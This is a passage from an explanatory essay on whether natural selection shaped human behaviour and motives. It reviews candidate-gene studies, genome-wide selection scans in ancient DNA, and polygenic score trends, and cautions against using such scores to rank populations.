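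They began with studies in which carriers of the short allele were more prone to anxiety and depression under stress. A collectivist society might protect carriers by offering more social support, so the allele could spread there without the usual harm. This would have been gene–culture coevolution in a central part of human motivation, with a learned value and an inherited emotional disposition each favouring the other.

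The statistics treat nations as independent data points, but many nations share ancestry and culture. China, Japan and South Korea have related populations and a long history of shared ideas, and Britain, Australia and the United States share a language and many recent ancestors. Anthropologists call this lack of independence Galton's problem, and Dediu notes that it applies to genes as well as to languages and customs.

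The problem can make a weak result look overwhelming. With 29 independent nations, a correlation of 0.7 or stronger would arise by chance about once in 40,000 tries. If the nations amounted to only five independent groups, it would arise nearly once in five tries. Any allele that is common in East Asia and rarer in Europe will correlate across these nations with collectivism, and also with unrelated customs such as using chopsticks.

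A fairer test would check whether the short allele correlates with collectivism more strongly than random alleles from the same populations do. In *Testing the null hypothesis* (2011), a reply to Chiao and Blizinsky, Eisenberg and Hayes argued that researchers must start by assuming that ordinary population history explains such correlations. It would also help to compare neighbouring peoples with similar ancestry but different values, much as Livingstone compared neighbouring peoples in West Africa.

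Selection on the gene may nevertheless have happened. Taub and Page (2016), in *Molecular Signatures of Natural Selection for Polymorphic Genes*, reviewed the evidence for ten well-known dopamine and serotonin genes, including 16 recent genome scans. Only SLC6A4 had consistent support. Three of the scans found signs of selection on it, which seems to have begun 20,000 to 25,000 years ago in East Asia and possibly in Europe. Only one scan found signs of selection on DRD4, among the Biaka of Central Africa.

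These dates are long before farming or states, and no one has a good measure of collectivism in the Ice Age. The scans may also have picked up selection on a neighbouring gene. Even if selection favoured SLC6A4 itself, the reason may not have been its effect on the mind, since most of the body's serotonin is in the gut.

### The test on depression

Chiao and Blizinsky's explanation required the short allele to affect anxiety or depression. Border and colleagues (2019) tested that premise, among many others, in *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses for Major Depression*. They examined the 18 genes most often studied in connection with depression, including SLC6A4, the most studied of all. Each gene had been the subject of at least ten publications.

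Their samples ranged from about 62,000 to 443,000 people, depending on the analysis, while many of the original studies had only a few hundred. They used several definitions of depression, in case one was poor. They also tested whether each variant mattered only for people who had suffered hardship, such as childhood abuse, because supporters of the serotonin hypothesis had often argued that stress brought out the allele's effect.

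Border and colleagues found no clear evidence that any of the variants was linked to depression, with or without hardship. As a group, the 18 genes were no more strongly associated with depression than genes picked at random. They also calculated that errors in measuring depression were unlikely to have concealed effects as large as those the earlier studies had reported.

Later work confirms that genes influence depression. In 2025 the Psychiatric Genomics Consortium compared 688,808 people who had had major depression with more than 4.3 million who had not, and found 697 associated variants, each of which changes the risk only slightly. Border's result therefore counts against the genes that researchers had chosen and the large effects they had claimed for them.

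### Why the method failed

The main reason is that single variants have tiny effects on behaviour. O'Connor and colleagues estimated that about 12,000 variants influence college education. If these contributed equally to a heritability of 20%, each would explain less than 0.002% of the differences between people. A study would need about 470,000 participants for an 80% chance of detecting a given variant, even at the lenient 5% significance level.

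Small studies both miss such effects and produce false ones. Suppose a variant explains 0.1% of the variation in a trait, which would be large by current standards, and a researcher tests it in 200 people. The result will be significant about 7% of the time. In a sample this small, a result is significant only if the variant appears to explain at least 1.9% of the variation, so every significant result exaggerates the effect at least 19-fold. About one in nine significant results will also have the direction of the effect wrong.

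Most candidates probably have no effect worth measuring. If 50 in every 1,000 were real and of this size, studies of 200 people would yield about four true discoveries and 48 false ones. Because of publication bias, in which journals prefer positive results and researchers often do not submit negative ones, a reader of the published papers would see about 50 discoveries and few of the roughly 950 negative results.

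*Evidence of genotypic adaptation to the exposure to volcanic risk* reports, based on 258 people, that those with two different versions of DRD4 had an advantage in an area at risk from a volcano. The paper presents a significant result from such a modest sample as a sign that selection on the gene would be easy to study in other dangerous places. The history of DRD4 research suggests instead that a significant result from so few people is likely to be a fluke or an exaggeration.

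Evolutionary explanations gave researchers further freedom, because they could find one to fit almost any result. Taub and Page collect many examples. One contrasts "warriors", who cope well with threats, with "worriers", who have better memory and attention. Another explains the variation in DRD4 as a balance between faithful fathers and men who pursue many partners. Researchers have used the gene's 7R allele to explain migration, infidelity and the defence of cattle. If an association with any of these traits would count as a success, a researcher who measures several traits has several chances of finding one by luck.

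Population stratification, in which differences in ancestry coincide with differences in environment, is another source of error. In a study that mixed people of East Asian and European descent, the short serotonin transporter allele would be associated with using chopsticks simply because it is more common in East Asians. A larger sample would only make this false association more statistically significant. Rushton and colleagues guarded against stratification by limiting their main analysis to white participants, but ancestry and environment vary together even within Europe.

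Behavioural traits are especially vulnerable to confounding because schooling, income and family customs differ between places and groups. *How population stratification led to a decade of sensationally false genetic findings* describes a comparison of ordinary genetic studies with studies of differences within families, which remove most of this confounding. The estimated share of apparent genetic effects due to confounding was about 10% for height, but more than 60% for cognitive performance and for ADHD.

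### What the failures leave open

The failure of these studies counts against claims about particular alleles. We have no good reason to think that a brain-size gene swept through Europe as cities arose, that 7R spread because restless children were useful to nomads, or that collectivism spread the short allele of the serotonin transporter gene.

A common allele that affected depression or attention as strongly as the lactase allele affects digestion would have stood out immediately in samples of this size, but none has appeared in them or in the genome-wide studies that followed. The search for a behavioural counterpart to lactase therefore probably failed because no such allele exists, at least among the common variants and the traits that researchers have studied well.

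Selection could still have changed behaviour in ways these methods would miss. Taub and Page conclude that chance and population history best explain the variation in the dopamine and serotonin genes other than SLC6A4. But they also point out that selection takes about 500,000 years to leave a distinctive trace in human DNA when it keeps two alleles in circulation, for example because bold people do well when most others are cautious. If farming or city life had begun to favour such a mixture, the usual tests could not yet recognise it.

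A study of one gene, however large, would miss small shifts in the frequencies of thousands of alleles. If everyone already carried an allele that changed a motivational drive, no comparison between living people could reveal its effect, which is one reason to compare modern human genes with those of archaic humans.

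## Genome-wide scans: which kinds of trait the selected variants affect

Genome-wide scans test variants throughout the genome for signs of selection, rather than only variants in genes chosen in advance. They can therefore help show whether selection changed immunity and digestion more than behaviour, or whether researchers just studied immunity and digestion first. The selected variants they find do disproportionately affect these two traits, most clearly immunity. But the scans detect only alleles with fairly large advantages, and a typical allele that affects behaviour is very unlikely to have an advantage that large.

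### Sweeps in the DNA of living people

The first genome-wide scans searched the DNA of living people for long unbroken stretches around common alleles. Recombination gradually breaks up the stretch around a new mutation, so if many people share a long stretch, the mutation in it probably spread fast.

The length of the unbroken DNA around a mutation gives a rough date for the mutation. It averages about 500,000 letters on each side after 200 generations, or about 5,600 years, but only 50,000 after 2,000 generations, so this kind of evidence fades within some tens of thousands of years.

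Other scans look for alleles that are much more common in one population than in others, or for regions with an excess of rare variants, which build up after a sweep removes older variation. Many scans calculate such a measure across the whole genome and report the most extreme regions, such as the top 1%. Some regions would fall in the top 1% even without selection, so these lists contain an unknown number of false positives.

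Hawks recalls that one of these early studies, led by Benjamin Voight, found signs of selection in more than 600 regions of the genome. Hawks's team estimated in 2007 that selection had affected about one gene in seven over the past 40,000 years.

These methods work best for new mutations with a strong advantage. An allele that existed for thousands of generations before it became useful is already found on many stretches of DNA, so no single stretch becomes common when the allele spreads. Hawks adds that many of the statistical models assumed a static population, although real populations grew, mixed and died out. Such a scan would detect practically no polygenic adaptation.

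### Brain genes in the early lists

By 2010, genome scans and single-gene studies had identified about 125 genes that showed signs of selection and might have responded to human culture. They are grouped here by function, and two of them appear in two groups each.

| Function | Entries |
| --- | --- |
| Immunity and resistance to disease | 31 |
| Nervous system and brain development | 28 |
| Digestion and processing of food and alcohol | 21 |
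| Skin, hair and eyes | 21 |
| Energy use and tolerance of heat or cold | 16 |
| Breakdown of plant toxins | 4 |
| Skeleton | 4 |
| Teeth and jaw muscles | 2 |

The nervous system has 28 entries, second only to immunity, so a simple count does not show that selection did not affect the brain. But the count is not a fair test, because these genes were candidates for a cultural explanation rather than a random sample of selected genes. A large share of human genes are also active in the brain, so even a random list would include many of them.

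The brain genes also had the weakest links to culture. Researchers could connect the lactase gene with dairying, which only some peoples practised. The suggested causes for the nervous-system genes were complex thought, social intelligence and language. Every human society has these, so researchers cannot compare peoples with and without them.

The evidence linking the genes to behaviour was no stronger. Several of the 28 genes encode receptors or other parts of the junctions between nerve cells, and two encode smell receptors, but a role in the nervous system does not show what the selected variant did. The list includes ASPM, microcephalin and the serotonin transporter gene, but larger studies did not confirm their supposed effects on intelligence or depression. It also includes FOXP2, in which damaging mutations impair speech. People today share the changes that made FOXP2 famous, so those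 changes cannot explain differences between farmers and foragers.

Some genes that might affect a drive are grouped under other functions. For example, the receptors for leptin and neuropeptide Y help the brain control hunger, but their genes are listed under food and energy. Nobody has shown that selection on these genes changed how hungry people feel. If it did, a change in motivation would be counted as a change in metabolism.

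### How the largest scan works

Ancient DNA lets researchers follow an allele's frequency directly. Akbari and colleagues had DNA from 15,836 ancient West Eurasians, including new data from 10,016 of them, and from 6,438 living people. They tested 9.7 million variants one at a time, leaving out close relatives for these tests, which reduced the ancient sample to 13,936.

Migration is the main difficulty in detecting selection. When farmers from Anatolia moved into Europe, and later when herders arrived from the steppe, alleles common among the newcomers became more common without selection. Earlier scans usually modelled later populations as mixtures of earlier ones and looked for alleles that did not fit. Akbari and colleagues instead measured how similar each person's genome was to everyone else's, then tested whether knowing when people lived improved predictions of which alleles they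 carried.

For each allele they fitted the usual straight line for its log odds, with an added term, g, for ancestry:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α + s × t + g

Here p is the allele's frequency in the population where a person lived, and α sets its present level. If an allele became more common only because steppe herders brought it with them, g can account for the rise and s stays near zero. If selection favoured the allele, it should also have become more common over time among people of similar ancestry. Hawks compares detecting selection this way to finding an asteroid by its movement against the stars, except that the stars are moving too.

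Akbari and colleagues count time in steps of two generations, so their selection coefficient, s, is roughly the advantage of having two copies of an allele. The advantage per copy is about half as large, so an allele with a given s spreads about half as fast as it would if s were the advantage of a single copy.

### Setting a threshold for real selection

The raw results were too extreme to accept without correction. Geneticists usually judge such results by a Z score, the number of standard errors by which an estimate differs from zero. The median squared Z score was 4.75 times the value expected by chance. A common remedy is to scale all the scores down until the median matches that expected value, but this assumes that selection has not affected most of the genome. Akbari and colleagues thought this assumption was unsafe because most variants lie close enough to a selected one to be inherited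 along with it.

They therefore used genome-wide association studies of living people as a check. Selection can favour an allele only if it affects a trait, but an allele can spread by chance without affecting any. About 1.3 million variants are strongly associated with at least one of 452 traits in UK Biobank. The proportion of variants with such an association rose with the strength of the evidence for selection on them, up to a Z score of 8.23, then levelled off at about 5.2 times the rate for random variants of similar frequency.

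Akbari and colleagues reason that if many false positives remained beyond this point, a stricter threshold would remove some of them and the proportion would keep rising. They conclude that more than 99% of the variants beyond it have been under selection or are markers for others that have. Some of the fivefold excess arises because variants near important genes are more likely to affect traits, whether or not they were selected. Adjusting for this reduces the excess to about 2.4 times, but it still levels off at the same point.

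Akbari and colleagues simulated populations with a history like Europe's and found an excess of trait-associated variants only when they included directional selection, which supports their method. In the real data, the DNA around the strongest signals also has the pattern that a favoured allele leaves when nearby variants spread with it.

Of the 479 places that passed the threshold, 69 are in the HLA region of immune genes. A much looser threshold, at which half of the results should be false, gives 7,689 places outside that region. Akbari and colleagues therefore estimate at least 3,800 separate cases of directional selection, most of which they cannot identify individually.

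They also rechecked 38 places outside the HLA region that met the standard threshold in at least one of five earlier scans. Only 18 passed the new test. Most of the others seem to have reflected effects of migration that the earlier methods didn't fully correct for. Four of those five scans used ancient DNA, so the older lists based only on DNA from living people deserve at least as much doubt.

### Enrichment by kind of trait

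Akbari and colleagues calculated heritability enrichment for 107 traits. For each trait, they divided the share of heritability that selected variants account for by those variants' share of all variants. If selected variants made up 1% of all variants but accounted for 5% of the heritability of a blood measurement, the enrichment would be 5. A value of 1 means no excess. The calculation adjusts for 97 other features of the variants, such as how common they are and whether they lie within a gene.

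The last column of the table compares selection in the Bronze Age with selection in the period before it. A Z score above 1.96 conventionally counts as a significant increase.

| Kind of trait | Traits | Enrichment (95% interval) | Bronze Age increase (Z) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blood, immunity and inflammation | 20 | 5.68 (3.12 to 8.24) | 3.96 |
| Biomarkers | 9 | 5.21 (3.17 to 7.26) | 3.07 |
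| Cardiometabolic | 20 | 2.07 (1.27 to 2.87) | 3.58 |
| Life history and reproduction | 7 | 1.89 (0.92 to 2.86) | 2.54 |
| Behavioural | 13 | 1.23 (0.99 to 1.46) | 1.96 |
| Mental, psychiatric and nervous | 13 | 0.99 (0.90 to 1.08) | −0.61 |
| Other | 25 | 1.86 (1.23 to 2.49) | 2.83 |

The difference between immune and behavioural traits is too large to be due to chance, because the lower limit of the interval for immune traits is more than twice the upper limit for behavioural ones. The contrast with cardiometabolic traits (those of the heart, blood vessels and metabolism) is less certain because the intervals overlap slightly.

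The result for life history and reproduction is the hardest to interpret because it comes from only seven traits and its interval runs from no excess to nearly threefold. This uncertainty is unfortunate because a correction of human motives would matter most for reproduction.

An enrichment value near 1 does not rule out selection on a trait. If a trait's heritability is spread almost evenly across thousands of variants throughout the genome, any few hundred regions will contain a roughly proportionate share of it, whether or not selection acted there. The more polygenic a trait is, the smaller its enrichment can be.

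O'Connor and colleagues estimated the effective number of variants for different traits, a measure with a maximum of about 49,000. Dividing that maximum by a trait's effective number gives a rough estimate of how much heritability a variant that matters to the trait typically carries, relative to the average variant. The ratio is about 45 for rheumatoid arthritis, 3.5 for schizophrenia and only 1.5 for the number of children a person has.

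Even if every selected allele had spread because it affected how many children people had, the enrichment for that trait might have been only about 1.5, which is well within the interval for life history and reproduction. The data are therefore compatible with either a great deal of selection on fertility or none.

The result for mental traits is more informative. If most of the 479 signals had arisen from effects on a trait like schizophrenia, the enrichment should have been roughly 2 to 3.5, but its upper limit is 1.08. Effects on mental illness can therefore explain very few of the strong signals, although this limit is for an average over 13 traits, and one of them could be an exception.

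### The smallest advantage the scan detected

Akbari and colleagues give the same general explanation for the missing brain signals. They think the alleles with selection coefficients large enough to pass the threshold are concentrated in immune traits, while selection on brain traits is spread over so many alleles that most fall short. In support, they found an excess of heritability for psychiatric traits among variants whose associations with those traits were too weak to pass the usual threshold.

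The smallest selection coefficient among the detected alleles outside the HLA region was 0.43%, or an advantage of about 0.2% per copy. Over 10,000 years, an advantage of that size would raise an allele's frequency from 30% to about 47%.

A typical allele for a behavioural trait is very unlikely to have had such a large advantage. If 12,000 variants contribute equally to a heritability of 20%, as in the earlier example of college education, each copy of a common variant changes the trait by about 0.006 standard deviations. For such a variant to have an advantage of 0.2% per copy, people one standard deviation above average would need to have about 37% more surviving children than the average person. Over 10,000 years, selection that strong would move the trait's average by about 25 standard deviations, an implausibly large change.

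The tendency to sunburn has an effective number of only about 100 variants, so with the same heritability, a typical allele would change it by about 0.06 standard deviations. The scan would have a chance of detecting that allele if people one standard deviation from the average had only about 3% more surviving children. Selection of that strength would move the trait by a little over two standard deviations in 10,000 years, which is a large but possible change.

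The scan would therefore miss typical alleles that affect schooling or the desire for children under any realistic strength of selection, though it might have detected one with ten times the typical effect. So the lack of enrichment is some evidence that common alleles with unusually large effects on behaviour have rarely spread in the past 10,000 years, which agrees with the failure of the candidate-gene studies.

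This detection bias would be enough to make strong signals cluster in immune traits even if selection had acted just as strongly on behaviour. But the bias is not evidence that it did, and infections affect survival much more directly than temperament does.

### The Bronze Age and the role of farming

Akbari and colleagues estimated selection separately for each period and examined the 5% of variants most likely to have come under stronger selection. Selection on immune and cardiometabolic traits was clearly stronger in the Bronze Age, which began roughly 5,000 years ago in much of Europe, than among the hunter-gatherers and early farmers before it. They suggest new diets, larger populations and closer contact with animals as possible reasons. Irving-Pease and colleagues likewise suspected that exposure to more pathogens in the Bronze Age caused the selection they found on HLA genes.

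The increase for behavioural traits was at the conventional limit of significance, but one such result among seven kinds of trait is not surprising. Mental traits showed no increase. No single category changed significantly between the Bronze Age and later history.

Farming reached most of Europe long before the Bronze Age, which does not fit well with the simple explanation that the first farms brought new diseases. In *1,000 ancient genomes uncover 10,000 years of natural selection in Europe*, Le, Smith and colleagues (2022) sorted signals of selection among 1,291 people by period. The signals specific to the start of farming were associated with diet, body weight and how the body processes fats. This suggests that farming may have affected metabolism more than immunity, although the study found signals at only 25 places in the genome across all periods.

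Evidence from living people also casts doubt on farming as the main cause of selection on immunity. A scan of complete genomes from 1,092 foragers, farmers and herders in eight regions of Africa, Asia and Oceania found widespread recent selection on immune genes in all three groups. If farm life had been uniquely dangerous, the farmers should have shown more of this selection than the others. Some allele frequencies varied with how people obtained food, but these were in genes for other processes, such as metabolism and sperm production.

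The comparison is imperfect because many present-day foragers have lived near farmers for centuries and can catch the same infections, and because scans of this kind also detect selection from tens of thousands of years ago, when everyone foraged. It is still a good reason not to treat every selected immune allele as a response to agriculture. Foragers trade, travel and gather in camps, all of which can spread disease, and some of the selection may have had no cultural cause.

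### Other parts of the world

Barton and colleagues applied the same type of model to about seven million variants in 1,862 ancient East Eurasians and found 40 significant signals of selection. As in the west, the selected variants had an especially strong effect on immune and cardiometabolic traits.

The two populations had separated long before farming and took up food production independently, so the concentration in immunity and metabolism is unlikely to be an accident of European history. But both studies would tend to miss the same weakly selected alleles, so their agreement cannot rule out detection bias. The number of signals found also depends heavily on sample size. Barton and colleagues sampled about an eighth as many people and found about a twelfth as many signals.

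A different method points to similar kinds of trait. In *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA*, Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026) studied 7,244 people from five regions. They estimated each population's mix of ancestries, predicted each allele's frequency from that mix, and looked for large departures from the prediction. They found 24 signals in Europe, four in East Asia, three in the Americas and none in South Asia or Africa. Those with known functions mostly involve diet, skin colour and immunity.

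This method is even more limited to detecting strong selection. In Europe, where Colbran and colleagues had the most data, it would detect only about half of the alleles with a selection coefficient of 2%. Its power was lowest in Africa, so the absence of signals there is very weak evidence that selection was absent. Hawks's 2007 study of living people found strong selection in African populations, somewhat earlier than elsewhere. DNA survives less well in hot climates, so that finding will be difficult to confirm with ancient genomes.

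### Selection that changes direction or holds a trait still

The main test by Akbari and colleagues assumes that the selection coefficient was constant across the region and over time, so it can miss local selection and reversals like the one at TYK2. Colbran and colleagues let the strength of selection vary over time and found substantial changes even at the best-known genes. For example, selection on the lactase allele in Europe was strong until about 100 generations ago and then declined.

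Changes in selection over time probably hide more of the evidence for selection on motives than on immunity. A gene that helps fight a particular microbe may stay useful as long as the microbe is common, but customs can change a motive's effect on reproduction much sooner.

Scans for trends also miss selection that keeps a trait stable. Colbran and colleagues counted the alleles that raise each of 33 traits. For waist-to-hip ratio in women, the counts were closer to the values predicted from ancestry than expected by chance. They conclude that selection has kept the ratio near an optimum in populations around the world. They found no such effect in men. Selection could have kept a motivational drive stable in the same way, and a list of rising alleles would not show it.

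### Traits that nobody has measured

Researchers can find enrichment only for traits they have measured in many thousands of people. Large genetic databases contain plenty of data on blood counts, cholesterol and body weight. They often record how many children people have, but rarely how much people wanted them. Few have good measures of sexual jealousy, the wish for status or tenderness towards babies. The 13 behavioural traits are therefore a poor sample of human motives.

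About 180 of the 479 places in the genome have no independent association with any trait that Akbari and colleagues examined in UK Biobank. Some of these may affect resistance to infections that are now rare in Britain. Others could affect motives that nobody has measured, but there is no positive evidence for that.

Some of the measured traits may also reflect changes in motivation. For example, much of the genetic influence on body weight acts through the brain, partly by changing appetite. Some of the excess in cardiometabolic traits could therefore come from selection on hunger, though it could equally come from changes in how the body stores fat.

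Hawks thinks that accounts of human adaptation pay too little attention to people's choices. He argues that the people with the most descendants today were those who made larger groups work, put up with unfamiliar food and looked after half-wild animals, and that any genes slightly correlated with those choices spread as a result. Culture could plausibly have changed human temperament this way, but Hawks does not identify any such genes. If each had only a slight effect, researchers would have to add up the changes in thousands of them.

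## Polygenic scores in ancient DNA: cognition, mental illness and behaviour

A polygenic score adds up thousands of small genetic effects, so a trend in the average score can reveal selection that is too weak to detect in any single allele. Akbari and colleagues found such trends in West Eurasia over the past 10,000 years for scores that today predict intelligence, schooling, income, mental illness and smoking. The evidence for selection is fairly good for the schooling score. But nobody knows which trait selection favoured, and it may not have been a mental trait.

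### Scoring an ancient genome

To calculate a score, geneticists count how many copies of each relevant allele a person has, multiply each count by the allele's estimated effect, and add up the results. The estimates come from a genome-wide association study (GWAS), which tests millions of variants in living people for a statistical link with a trait. Suppose three alleles change years of schooling by 0.03, −0.02 and 0.01 per copy. Someone with two copies of the first, one of the second and none of the third has a score of 0.04.

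The calculation is the same for someone who died 5,000 years ago, but ancient DNA has many gaps. Akbari and colleagues filled them by predicting each missing letter from the letters around it, using the complete genomes of living people as a reference. They left out the HLA region, where a few immune alleles with large effects could have dominated a score.

They then fitted a line through the scores, with a correction for ancestry like the one in their tests of single alleles:

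score = α + γ × t + g + e

Here t is the date when a person lived, in units of 10,000 years, α is a constant, g accounts for ancestry and e for other differences between individuals. The slope, γ (gamma), is the change in the average score over 10,000 years among people of similar ancestry, measured in standard deviations of the score among living people.

A γ of 0.74 for intelligence means that the polygenic score rose by 0.74 standard deviations, which predicts a smaller rise in intelligence itself. If the score accounts for 10% of the variance in test results today, the predicted rise is about 0.23 standard deviations, or 3.5 IQ points. This estimate assumes that the alleles had the same effects in the Bronze Age as in modern Britain. It also excludes alleles that the score omits, which may have become more or less common.

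A score can also include variants that do nothing at all, as *Genomic prediction of IQ is modern snake oil* points out.

### Trends over 10,000 years

Akbari and colleagues applied three tests to the results of 563 GWAS. The first was γ, and the second was the same calculation using only the direction of each allele's effect. The third was the correlation across the genome between an allele's effect on the trait and its selection coefficient. After adjusting for the number of GWAS, they found that 44 passed all three tests. The table gives most of the results they highlight, each with a standard error of 0.12 or 0.13.

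| Score | Change in 10,000 years (standard deviations) |
| --- | --- |
| Household income | +1.12 |
| Walking pace | +0.87 |
| Intelligence | +0.74 |
| Years of schooling | +0.63 |
| Bipolar disorder | −0.63 |
| Smoking | −0.68 |
| Schizophrenia | −0.74 |
| Overall health decline | −0.83 |
| Body fat percentage | −1.04 |

Very weak selection could produce changes of this size. A rise of 0.74 over about 345 generations is 0.002 per generation. To cause it, people with an intelligence score one standard deviation above average would have needed about 0.2% more surviving children than average, or 2.004 where the average was two.

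To find out how widely each change was spread across the genome, Akbari and colleagues removed the region that contributed most to it, tested again, and repeated this until the signal disappeared. They had to remove 584 regions for bipolar disorder, 825 for schizophrenia, and between 449 and 1,056 for intelligence, schooling and income, compared with 79 for skin colour. The genome contains only about 1,750 separate regions of that size, so unless many of the removed regions overlapped, some of these signals involve around half the genome.

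Selection on highly polygenic traits should produce this pattern, but so would errors caused by ancestry differences, which also extend across the whole genome and grow as more variants are added to the score.

Most of the change in the three cognitive scores happened before about 2,000 years ago, and the trend since then is close to zero. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Why the Bronze Age was an inflection point in human evolution*, David Reich, who led the study with Ali Akbari, says selection on the intelligence score was strongest between 4,000 and 2,000 years ago, at a rate of about two standard deviations per 10,000 years. The score would have risen by about 0.4 standard deviations in that time. Reich was surprised that selection did not continue in the more complex societies that followed.

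### The height mistake

Research on height is the main reason to be suspicious of such trends. Northern Europeans are taller on average than southern Europeans, and geneticists found that alleles linked with tallness were more common in the north. For about a decade, many believed that recent selection had caused the difference.

In 2019, Sohail and colleagues and Berg and colleagues separately showed that most of this evidence was an artefact of population stratification. The earlier effect estimates came from GWAS that combined many groups of Europeans. When the researchers instead used estimates from UK Biobank, whose participants have more uniform ancestry, the signal of selection shrank greatly. Reich was a corresponding author of one of the two papers, so his team knew this problem well.

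Candidate-gene studies were open to the same error, but a polygenic score adds up many small errors. In a simulation in *How population stratification led to a decade of sensationally false genetic findings*, one of two populations is taller for purely environmental reasons, yet a score from a GWAS that mixes them shows a large genetic difference in height. If some alleles in the score do affect height, the score will also predict who is taller within each population, which makes the false difference between them more convincing.

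The same error can cause migration to produce a false trend in scores over time. If a GWAS has wrongly linked greater height with alleles that steppe herders brought to Europe, the average height score will rise when the herders arrive, even without selection.

In ancient DNA, Akbari and colleagues found a highly significant change in the polygenic score for height before they corrected for ancestry (P = 7 × 10⁻¹⁵⁹), but no significant trend afterwards (P = 0.21). Irving-Pease and colleagues likewise suggest that the height difference between northern and southern Europe reflects different amounts of steppe ancestry rather than selection.

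Earlier findings about intelligence may have the same problem. *Evolutionary Trajectories of Complex Traits in European Populations of Modern Humans* reports that scores for both height and intelligence rose in Europe after the Neolithic, the period when farming spread. If migration explains the rise in height scores, it may also explain some of the rise in intelligence scores.

The height result shows that the correction by Akbari and colleagues can remove a large false trend. Schooling is harder to correct because family background and region influence it much more than they influence height. *How population stratification led to a decade of sensationally false genetic findings* describes work by Smith and colleagues (2025), who found that a large GWAS of schooling was still biased by differences between northern and southern Europeans, despite the usual precautions. They also detected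 the effects of stratification in ancient DNA.

### Checks with East Asians and families

One way to avoid this problem is to use a GWAS of East Asians. It may have its own errors from stratification, but they should be unrelated to the history of northern and southern Europe. If alleles that predict more schooling in East Asia also became more common in ancient Europe, European stratification cannot be the reason.

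Akbari and colleagues repeated their tests for 31 traits using genetic effects measured in East Asians. The results correlated with the original ones at 0.43 to 0.81, depending on the test, although the East Asian studies were typically less than a third as large. Schooling was the only trait that passed all three tests after correction for the number of traits. On the third test, chance alone would produce a result this strong about four times in a trillion.

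This is the best evidence that the schooling trend is real. The alleles also predict schooling in a very different society, so it is less likely that they matter only in British schools.

Family studies provide another check. A child inherits one of each parent's two alleles at random, so genetic differences between siblings do not depend on the family's region or income. Akbari and colleagues again found a rise in the schooling score when they used effects estimated within families, with P values between 0.016 and 0.029. Schooling was the only one of 34 traits with a P value below 0.05 on all three tests.

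This support is modest because the family studies typically had only about 13,000 participants and the three tests use the same data, so they are not independent. With 34 traits, one or two should pass any single test by luck. However, Akbari and colleagues had focused on schooling because its GWAS were the largest, not because it did well in the family data, so luck is a less likely explanation.

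They also tested alleles that parents had but did not pass on, which can influence a child's schooling through the home environment. These alleles showed a trend on only one of the three tests.

The checks support the direction of the schooling trend more firmly than its size. If stratification has distorted the estimated effects, the true change could be noticeably larger or smaller than 0.63. The trend for household income is the largest of the cognitive and behavioural trends, but it needs even more caution because income is among the traits for which ordinary GWAS are most confounded.

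### Why the scores cannot rank populations

These trends come from comparing earlier and later people of similar ancestry. Comparing average scores between different populations is far less reliable, even when the effect estimates come from a good GWAS.

*How population stratification led to a decade of sensationally false genetic findings* illustrates this with an ADHD score from a GWAS that had detected almost no genetic influence on the disorder, so the score should have been nearly meaningless. Yet the European average was nearly one standard deviation below the global mean, and the African and East Asian averages were more than half a standard deviation above it. When the effects were estimated within families, the averages of four of the five populations moved to the other side of the mean.

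A score for cognitive performance, which does have some predictive power, was also unstable. The order of the populations depended on whether the effect estimates came from ordinary or family-based GWAS, and on a technical setting that researchers cannot reliably choose in advance.

Stratification is only one cause of error in polygenic scores. Most variants in a score are markers that lie near the variants with real effects, and a marker that predicts a trait well in one population may predict it poorly in another. A GWAS of Europeans also misses alleles that are rare in Europe but important elsewhere.

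Two populations can have the same average genetic value for a heritable trait even if their allele frequencies differ, although some people argue otherwise. As Kleman, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Tread lightly interpreting group differences in genetic risk*, one population may have more of the trait-raising alleles at some places in the genome and fewer at others, so that the differences cancel out. In the paper's simulations of two populations that had been separate for 1,000 generations, the amount of variation due to differences in allele frequency was unrelated to the difference in the populations' average genetic values.

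Statistical adjustments do not solve the problem either. When Kleman and colleagues applied a standard adjustment to scores for skin colour, it removed all the differences between populations, even though large genetic differences certainly exist for this trait. Without other evidence, researchers cannot tell whether a difference is real by checking whether it survives adjustment.

The same warning applies to ancient populations. Reich says in the interview that European hunter-gatherers have an estimated polygenic score for intelligence three standard deviations below the present average, while early farmers score about the same as people today. But these populations had been separate for a very long time, and the genetic effects used to calculate the scores were estimated in living people with a different mixture of ancestry. The gap may be largely an artefact, and it isn't part of the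 0.74 trend, which Akbari and colleagues estimated after correcting for ancestry.

A rise in one region also doesn't show that its people ended up with higher scores than people elsewhere, because scores could have risen as much in other regions. Barton and colleagues found that selection in East Eurasia often favoured the same traits as in the west.

### What selection may have favoured

Schools did not exist for most of the period, and hardly anyone attended one until recently. Selection must therefore have acted on some other trait that the alleles associated with years of schooling also influence, and there are many candidates.

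The evidence doesn't single out intelligence, though it is an obvious candidate. Other researchers have divided the genetic influence on schooling into a cognitive part, which also affects test results, and a non-cognitive part, which covers the rest. Akbari and colleagues found significant trends in both parts and no significant difference between them. They found no trend in a score for brain volume, although brain volume shares some genetic influences with schooling.

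The non-cognitive part could include motivational traits such as persistence or patience. Reich suggests that selection may have favoured a general tendency to plan and defer gratification. Alleles that predict more schooling also predict that women have their first child later, so Reich speculates that selection alternated between favouring having many children and favouring having fewer and investing more in each.

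If that were right, it would be an important example of selection on reproductive motives. But Reich describes these ideas as hand-waving, and the link with later births may be modern. Staying in school is a reason to postpone having children, so alleles that keep people in school longer could delay births today without having done so in the Bronze Age.

Selection may instead have acted mainly on bodily traits. The alleles that raise the scores for schooling, income and intelligence overlap heavily with those that lower the scores for traits related to diabetes, such as body fat. If the genetic correlation between body fat and schooling were −0.3, selection for lower body fat alone would raise the schooling score by about 0.3 standard deviations, half the observed change. Selection on a mental trait could also have changed the body-fat score.

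Akbari and colleagues warn that mating patterns may have inflated some of the correlations between traits. For example, if people with more schooling tend to have children with slimmer partners, their children inherit alleles associated with both traits, which makes the traits appear more closely related than they are.

No one has identified a cultural cause for the cognitive trends. The Bronze Age brought denser settlements, new diseases and, in some places, writing and states, any of which could have contributed. Comparing regions where these changes happened at different times would be a useful test. Reich notes that the Bible and Homer celebrate courage, strength and beauty much more than intelligence, but the traits a society admires don't reliably predict who has more surviving children.

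The fall in the polygenic score for schizophrenia may not need a cultural explanation. If 1% of people developed the disorder, they had half as many surviving children as others, and the score accounted for 7% of the differences in risk, the score would fall by about 1.2 standard deviations in 10,000 years, more than the 0.74 observed. Reich speculates that milder forms of the same traits were sometimes an advantage, perhaps in religious traditions that valued visions. There is no direct evidence for this, but it might help explain why the risk alleles are still common.

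### Attention and mood

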